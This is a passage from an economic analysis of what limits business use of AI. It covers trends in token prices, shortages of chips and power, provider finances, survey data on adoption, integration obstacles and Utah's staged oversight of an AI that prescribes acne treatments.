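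*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reached the same range by multiplying the tokens each model used on a test by their price at the time. How fast prices fell depended heavily on the level of ability. On the science questions, the price of scoring in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The estimate for software bugs was about 5-fold, but it came from 13 observations, and the data are also consistent with no fall at all.

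Prices fall more slowly for someone who keeps buying the same class of model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These are falls of 47 and 36 per cent a year, compared with 80 per cent for a fivefold fall. The difference arises partly because buyers in each class also get better models over time.

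Cheaper tokens don't remove the work of fitting a system to each job. In a study of visual tasks by Svanberg and colleagues, that work mattered more than the price of computing.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. Sellers of these models compete and can't charge much more than their costs, so when their prices fall, the cause is mostly better technology. A faster fall in prices across all models suggests that other providers are also cutting their profit margins.

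The table applies this method to two tests. Multiplying the first three rows gives the last, apart from rounding.

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year |
| Better models and software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total fall in price | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Better models and software contributed most. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, and the small model then does similar work with less computation. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which lets the same chips produce roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

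Hardware improves more slowly and in spurts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, but it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The fall in prices could slow, because competition can cut profit margins only until they are gone. Epoch AI also suspects that models below a certain size will never make good general agents, and that small distilled models do better on tests than at real work.

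### Why bills rise anyway

The strongest models are getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, though the exact rate is uncertain because only a handful of models set records on each test. Higher spending accompanied about half of the measured progress on the science questions, but much less of it on mathematics and software.

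Agents use many more tokens than chatbots. An average request to a language model contains about 6,000 input tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), while an average request from a coding agent contains about 25,000. The agent also sends a new request at every step, usually including its earlier work. At 25,000 tokens a step, the agent that took 82 steps on the Kotlin programming tasks would read about 2 million tokens per task, about 340 times as many as an average language model request contains.

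Providers charge roughly a tenth as much for text that a model has recently processed. If 80 per cent of the agent's input gets this discount, the input still costs almost 100 times as much as an ordinary request. An agent can therefore make a firm's bill much larger even as the price per token falls, though it also does much more than answer one question.

Prices per token have sometimes risen at the top of the market too. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, a price that TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* described as a doubling.

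### What firms do about the bill

The heaviest corporate users of AI spend around $7,500 per employee per month, according to research by Ramp, a company that manages business spending, cited in Landymore (2026), *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. In June 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber limited AI spending to $1,500 per employee per month, shortly after one of its senior executives said that AI was not producing clear productivity gains for what it cost.

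Suppose an engineer costs a firm $200,000 a year. At Uber's limit, AI would cost $18,000 a year, so it would pay for itself if the engineer became 9 per cent more productive. At $7,500 a month, it would cost $90,000 a year, and the engineer would have to become 45 per cent more productive. Many firms could believe in a 9 per cent gain, but a 45 per cent gain needs strong evidence.

Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allowed some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, about 700 million each. Until recently, Meta and Amazon ran leaderboards of the staff who used the most AI, which encouraged people to use tokens whether or not they needed them. Some of the spending that firms are now cutting was probably waste, so useful work may fall by less than spending does.

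Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the use of coding agents by OpenAI researchers, who don't have to worry much about price, has recently been doubling roughly every month, valued at the prices customers pay. These researchers are unusually skilled and have early access to new models, so ordinary firms would not match their use even if tokens were free. Still, their use suggests that cost is limiting how deeply others use AI.

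### Shortages of chips, memory and power

Firms that can pay may still be unable to get as much AI as they want. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing about 3.4-fold. At those rates the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year, which can't continue for long. Either prices rise or people use less. The demand estimate relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and some of the growth in demand is for small, cheap models.

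Long documents and long agent sessions strain the supply of computing power most. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provide about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. Possible demand lay between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so the chips could easily meet it if requests were short but perhaps not if they were long.

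Providers have already rationed their services. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and gave them incentives to work at quieter times. The newsletter FutureParty reported that the cost of renting Blackwell chips had nearly doubled, and that OpenAI had dropped its video generator Sora to free up computing power.

Supply has improved since May, but apparently not enough to meet demand. In November, Epoch AI published an estimate that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. That month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

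Memory is one bottleneck. It makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and agents need a lot of it because they keep so much text in use. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the strongest models, or billions on efficient open ones.

There is less evidence on power. The largest data centres now need about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. They take about two years to build, so a site that nobody has begun planning won't ease a shortage in 2027. Some communities oppose them because of their effect on electricity prices and water supplies. OpenAI nevertheless tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, so power had not stopped the leading companies from growing by then.

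### Do today's prices cover the cost?

Landymore argues that tokens may now be as cheap as they will ever be, because providers are subsidising them to win customers. If so, a forecaster who assumes prices will keep falling could be badly wrong.

Anthropic's accounts give the best evidence. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.95 billion, most of it from customers who pay by the token. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the swing to computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice.

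Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $16.95 billion in the quarter, so it would have broken even if prices had been 3.3 per cent higher and customers had bought the same amount. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion, or about 59 per cent of revenue, on computing and infrastructure. That appears to include research as well as serving customers, so on average customers seem to pay more than it costs to run the models for them. Losses were much larger relative to revenue in 2025, when even an optimistic company projection showed a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion.

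Averages can hide subsidies to particular customers. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee and runs agents all day may cost the provider far more than the fee, and providers are likely to limit these users first. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (Euronews, 2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company will need much more revenue to pay for it, but growth is already slowing, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

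OpenAI's margins are less clear, but Epoch AI guesses that the company keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models after the cost of running them. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its open-weight Kimi K2.6 for little more than cost. Kimi K2.6 performs about as well as GPT-5 did in August 2025 and costs $4 per million output tokens. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Open models limit how far any provider can raise prices for abilities those models already match.

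If the sceptics are right that providers charge only half of what inference costs them, ending the subsidy would double prices. But if the price of a fixed level of ability kept falling fivefold a year, it would return to its earlier level in about five months. Ending the subsidy would therefore delay the fall in prices for routine work rather than prevent it. This doesn't apply to the strongest models, because their cost per task has been rising.

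### Two precedents

A comparison of AI's cost with a worker's wages describes only one year's prices, as did McKinsey's 2009 comparison of cloud prices with in-house computing costs. The AI comparison is even more likely to go out of date, because in-house computing was also getting cheaper, while wages rarely fall.

The other precedent is less encouraging. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI, where computing costs are falling but usage is growing so fast that total spending keeps rising.

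A rising total bill does not by itself show that cost limits use. Firms may be spending more because more tasks have become worth handing to AI, as you would expect when a friction fades. The Jevons effect becomes a friction when supply can't keep up with demand, because new uses then compete for the same chips and some of the saving goes to the chips' owners instead of the customer. Britain could usually dig more coal, but AI companies may have to wait two years for a new data centre.

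### Routine work and the strongest models

The five questions that help to separate fading frictions from lasting ones give different answers for the two kinds of work.

| Question | Work that cheaper models can do | Work that needs the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Is cost shrinking at a measured rate, with room left? | Yes, about 5- to 10-fold a year | No, it has been rising |
| Can someone who would profit remove it? | Yes, many sellers compete | Partly, since the few sellers gain from efficiency but can also charge high prices |
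| Does progress depend on complements? | Not much | Yes, on chips, memory and data centres |
| Do users tolerate it? | Yes | Many do, up to a limit |
| Is it a defect or a preference? | A defect | A defect |

For work that today's cheaper models can do, the cost of running AI is a temporary limit on its use, and for many tasks it has already stopped being one. If running the AI costs $1 and checking its output takes $12 of someone's time, cutting the running cost to 10 cents barely lowers the total. Even a forecaster who assumed that prices would fall half as fast as they have would predict that running the AI will soon be a negligible part of the cost of most routine work.

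Cost will probably still limit the use of AI in three years for work that needs the strongest models, because data centres take time to build and each improvement in ability has encouraged firms to attempt longer jobs that use more tokens. This forecast could be wrong if new chips or software relieve the memory shortage sooner than expected. Beyond about five years there is little basis for a forecast, since the measured trends cover only a few years and supply and demand can't go on growing at such different rates.

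A forecast about the cost of "the strongest models" needs to specify which year's models it means. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones, so abilities that only the most expensive models have today should soon be available more cheaply. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can first rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs then fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. A forecaster who expects that job to remain too expensive is assuming constant friction, but one who expects the best model of 2029 to be expensive is not.

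Cost also seems to affect how much firms use the strongest models more than whether they use them at all. Uber capped its engineers' spending but did not take the tools away.

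## Will integration into organisations go on slowing AI?

A firm that can afford AI and trusts its output still has to fit it into the way the firm works, which is the job of *integration*. Suppose an insurance company wants an AI agent to settle small claims for damaged cars. It has to deal with several things first:

- Access to data: the policy, the photographs and the customer's past claims may sit in separate systems, some of them full of errors.
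- Connection to old software: the program that pays claims may accept only what a person types on a screen.
- Permissions and security: an agent that can pay claims can also pay fraudulent ones, so someone has to decide what it may see and do.
- Staff skills: claims handlers need to learn when to overrule it.
- Redesign of work: if the handlers now check only unusual claims, managers have to change their targets, hours and perhaps their number.
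- Liability and regulation: someone has to answer for a claim that the agent wrongly refuses, and a regulator may not let software refuse claims at all.

### Many users, light use

The Census Bureau's latest figure for the share of American businesses using AI is 25.0 per cent, a little above what firms had predicted six months earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In computing and publishing the share is above 60 per cent. The overall figure for September 2023 was 3.7 per cent, though the bureau was then asking a narrower question (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

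AI use is much more common in large firms than in small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the bureau's data that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50. Because of an executive order, the bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October, explaining that this used to be called AI. The new wording could change the answers a little.

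Other counts are much higher. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure seems to come from customers of the spending-management company Ramp, who may be keener on new software than most firms. In a Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of surveys from late 2025, estimates of AI use among American firms range from 18 to 78 per cent. The low estimate counts every firm equally, while the high one weights firms by how many people they employ. If nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth firm, the only one using AI, has 910, then 10 per cent of firms use AI but 91 per cent of employees work at a firm that does.

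Weighting explains only part of that gap, however. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted the Census survey by employment, the survey's figure rose from 18 to 32 per cent. The remaining gap between 32 and 78 per cent must come from differences in whom the surveys asked and how they asked.

The surveys count adoption differently, but all find that most adopters use AI lightly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports McKinsey's annual survey of companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The table's British row comes from the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, and its row on American employees comes from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

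| Who was asked | Adoption | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses (Census Bureau) | 25% use AI | 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions last winter |
| American employees (Gallup, August 2026) | 53% use it at work at least a few times a year | 16% use it daily |
| British firms with 10 or more staff (ONS, June 2026) | 35% | 10% of adopters use it extensively |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% of firms | Executives average 1.5 hours a week |
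| Companies (McKinsey, August 2026) | Nearly 90% use it in at least one function | 37% report any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier |

British firms have taken up AI much faster than they have deepened their use of it. Adoption among firms with at least 10 staff nearly tripled from about 12 per cent in late 2023, while the average number of AI technologies per adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. The ONS takes this as a sign that AI has transformed few firms so far.

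The average could understate how much early adopters have expanded their use of AI, because new adopters usually start small and pull it down. Out of every 100 firms, 12 were using AI in 2023 and 35 are now. If the 23 new adopters use 1.4 technologies each, as the early adopters once did, an overall average of 1.6 means that the early adopters now use about 2.0. That is still not many, but their increase of 0.6 is three times the increase in the average.

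### The 95 per cent claim

In August 2025 many news outlets reported that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots were failing. The claim came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, and people have repeated it in at least three versions. In the report's opening lines, 95 per cent of *organisations* get no return. In another passage, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), 5 per cent of integrated *pilots* are "extracting millions in value" and the rest have no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada (2025) wrote that about 5 per cent of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth.

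These versions can't all describe the same measurement. A company with one profitable pilot out of ten has a 90 per cent failure rate but still gets some return. A pilot that saves $50,000 a year has succeeded by most people's standards, but it doesn't extract millions in value or raise revenue.

The evidence consisted of 52 interviews, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Five per cent of 52 is two or three organisations. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2 to 16 per cent. The researchers did not choose their sample at random, since they collected the survey responses at industry conferences.

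A bigger problem is that the widely quoted 95 per cent includes the 80 per cent of organisations that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated a tool built or bought for a particular task, 20 per cent had run a pilot, and 5 per cent had put one into full use. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to full use.

The project also has a stake in the diagnosis. NANDA stands for Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture, and the report blames poor integration and tools that don't learn, problems that better networks of agents might solve.

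The method supports a more modest claim, that few firms could point to a profit from specialised AI tools in the first half of 2025. Better surveys support this. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. But a firm with no measurable effect has not necessarily failed. The report came out in July, so a pilot that began that spring had only a few months to affect a firm's accounts. According to Fortune (2025), the report also found that staff at more than 90 per cent of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40 per cent of companies had official subscriptions. Any time those staff saved would not have shown up in a pilot's results.

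### Shafts, motors and the J-curve

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why electric power spread so slowly through American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first, most owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts. They saved some energy but kept the old layout, in which machines stood along the shafts and one repair could stop a whole section.

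The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Few owners would abandon a sound building for this, so the change spread only as old plants wore out and growing industries built new ones. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until about four decades after the first central power stations opened. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration in factory productivity in the 1920s to electric motors.

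Most firms seem to use AI as those first owners used motors, to do the same work somewhat faster. Gallup found that 65 per cent of employees in organisations with AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, the companies that gain most from AI, about 6 per cent of the total, tend to redesign their processes around it. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, as you would expect if established ways of working slow adoption.

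The comparison probably exaggerates how long organisations will take to integrate AI. An insurer can change how it handles claims without knocking anything down, and it can try a new process on one team for a month.

Redesign also makes the gains hard to see. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose 100 people produce $10 million of output a year, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, because official statistics mostly don't count a better process as something the firm produced. If all 100 people can then produce $11.5 million, measured productivity rises by 28 per cent, although the new process is only 15 per cent better than the old one. Plotted over time, measured productivity forms a J, dipping and then climbing past its starting point.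 The paper estimates that counting the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017.

A forecaster can't rely on the J-curve alone, because a firm at the bottom of the curve and a firm that is wasting its money can have identical accounts. The unchanged 37 per cent in McKinsey's survey is consistent with either. There is some evidence that the investment pays off, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more of their functions performed better. But good management may explain both the wider use and the better performance, as the ONS found that firms with stronger management practices were more likely to adopt AI.

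Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is more than twice what Acemoglu forecast for the whole economy over ten years, though the two forecasts probably refer to different measures of productivity.

### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (who is not the Kapoor of the lithography study) expect AI's economic effects to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes four processes: inventing better AI methods, building products with them, individuals starting to use the products, and organisations and laws changing to make full use of them. AI laboratories mainly control the first. The last depends on how quickly human institutions change, and a better model does little to speed that up.

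They expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because firms and regulators learn what goes wrong only once a system is in use. One example is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor no longer needed the prediction.

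The main reply is that a capable enough agent would do much of the integration itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that chatbots take a lot of work to build into a business but that a "drop-in remote worker" would not. Firms regularly hire people without redesigning anything. An insurer's new claims handler reads the manual, logs into the old payments program, and asks a colleague when something is unclear. If an agent can do the same, the insurer may not need to replace the program or tidy its records first.

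The disagreement is about how much of integration is work that agents can do, and how much is decisions and trust, which they can't take over.

Much of the cost of fitting AI to each job is engineering, and agents are best at writing software. The 2026 evidence suggests that they are already doing some of this work. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house. The share of large companies using agents widely rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year.

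But the share of smaller companies using agents widely stayed at 22 per cent. If agents made integration easy, you might expect small firms to gain most, because they have the fewest engineers. The gap could also have other causes, such as small firms having fewer tasks worth automating. On Cognition's tests, a project's maintainers would still reject about half of the best model's changes, so firms need people who can check what agents build. None of these surveys measured how long an integration project takes with and without agents, which would be the most direct test.

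Decisions have not sped up noticeably. In August 2026 only 26 per cent of American employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Employers also give a new human employee authority gradually, and if the employee does something seriously wrong, there is a person to hold responsible.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has begun to work out in steps how much authority an AI may have. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first for the United States. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes how oversight loosens:

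1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, they check a sample every week.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so a mistake should rarely do much harm. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

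The three stages turn a yes-or-no legal question into one that regulators can answer with evidence. If physicians find nothing wrong in 100 cases, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 3 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence). After 500 clean cases the upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent, which may be good enough for acne cream. If one mistake in a thousand would be too many for a drug, regulators would want about 3,000 clean cases, and probably more time to see what happened to the patients.

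During the first stage the AI saves physicians little time, because they still check everything. Someone counting adoption would record a prescribing AI as in use from the first day, but the savings begin to grow only when physicians check less.

Other places may not follow quickly. Each American state licenses its own doctors, and a single bad case can lead a regulator to tighten restrictions, as when California barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

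### Which obstacles will last longest?

The table applies the five questions that help separate fading frictions from lasting ones to each obstacle, starting with the shortest-lived. The durations are rough judgements of how long each obstacle will noticeably limit depth of use.

| Obstacle | Shrinking at a measured rate? | Can someone who would profit remove it? | Depends on others or the law? | Tolerated meanwhile? | Defect or preference? | Likely duration |
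|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to old software | Yes, indirectly: coding agents keep improving | Mostly | On software suppliers | Yes, people copy and paste | Defect | 1–3 years |
| Staff skills | Not measured well | Yes, employers | Hardly | Yes | Mostly defect | 2–5 years |
| Access to data | No | Yes, for a firm's own data | On privacy law | Partly | Defect | 3–5 years |
| Permissions and security | No | Partly | On security tools and insurers | Not for sensitive systems | Defect | 3–7 years |
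| Redesign of work | No | Yes, but some managers would lose by it | On all the obstacles above | Yes | Some of each | 5–15 years |
| Liability and regulation | Rarely | No, courts and regulators decide | Yes | Not by people it might harm | Some of each | Over 10 years for the riskiest work |

Old software comes first because agents are working on it directly, and it is the only item in the table on which anyone regularly measures their progress. The main risk to that estimate is that suppliers may restrict or charge for agents' access to their products. They have a reason to do so when customers start building their own replacements, much as cloud providers gained from making their services hard to leave.

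Lack of expertise is one of the obstacles British firms mention most, especially firms with 100 to 249 employees, about 18 per cent of which said it had delayed them. But 62 per cent of the firms that cite it are training or retraining staff, according to the ONS, and the tools are getting easier to use. Data problems will probably take longer to solve, because an agent can match up messy records but can't recover information that nobody wrote down. Hale (2026) reports in *UK firms are spending more on AI than ever before* that British firms blame data for holding them back even as their AI spending rises.

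Permissions are harder still, because an agent that can do more unaided can also cause more damage if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it. Firms can avoid the problem by giving agents little access, which is presumably one reason so many adopters use AI for only a few things.

Redesign ranks near the bottom because it can't happen until most of the other obstacles are gone, and because people have to want it. AlgeriaTech, summarising Gallup research, reports that 46 per cent of employees who have AI tools but don't use them prefer their current way of working. That preference may last, or it may be a reasonable response to tools that don't yet fit the job. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* found larger gains where AI fitted well into existing systems. New competitors could shorten the wait, since firms that start with AI have nothing to redesign.

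Surveys of firms seem to contradict the last row. British firms mention regulation less often than expertise or cost, and 41 per cent report no barriers at all. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI, 63 per cent said in a state survey that it did not apply to their work, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. About 22 per cent mentioned privacy or security, and only 7 per cent cost.

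But a firm meets legal obstacles only when it tries to let AI decide something important, and few have got that far. Firms that call AI "not applicable" are also judging it as it is now. In 1956, Howard Aiken thought computers were unsuited to doing a department store's billing. Some of the North Carolina firms are surely right that AI has little to offer them, but others will turn out to have underestimated it.

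Liability and regulation therefore slow AI in less of the economy than redesign does, but they may slow it for longer. States could copy Utah's stages within a few years for uses where mistakes do little harm and are quick to spot. Where harm is severe or slow to appear, the same stages would need thousands of cases and years of follow-up, and even a good record would not settle who is liable when the AI is wrong.
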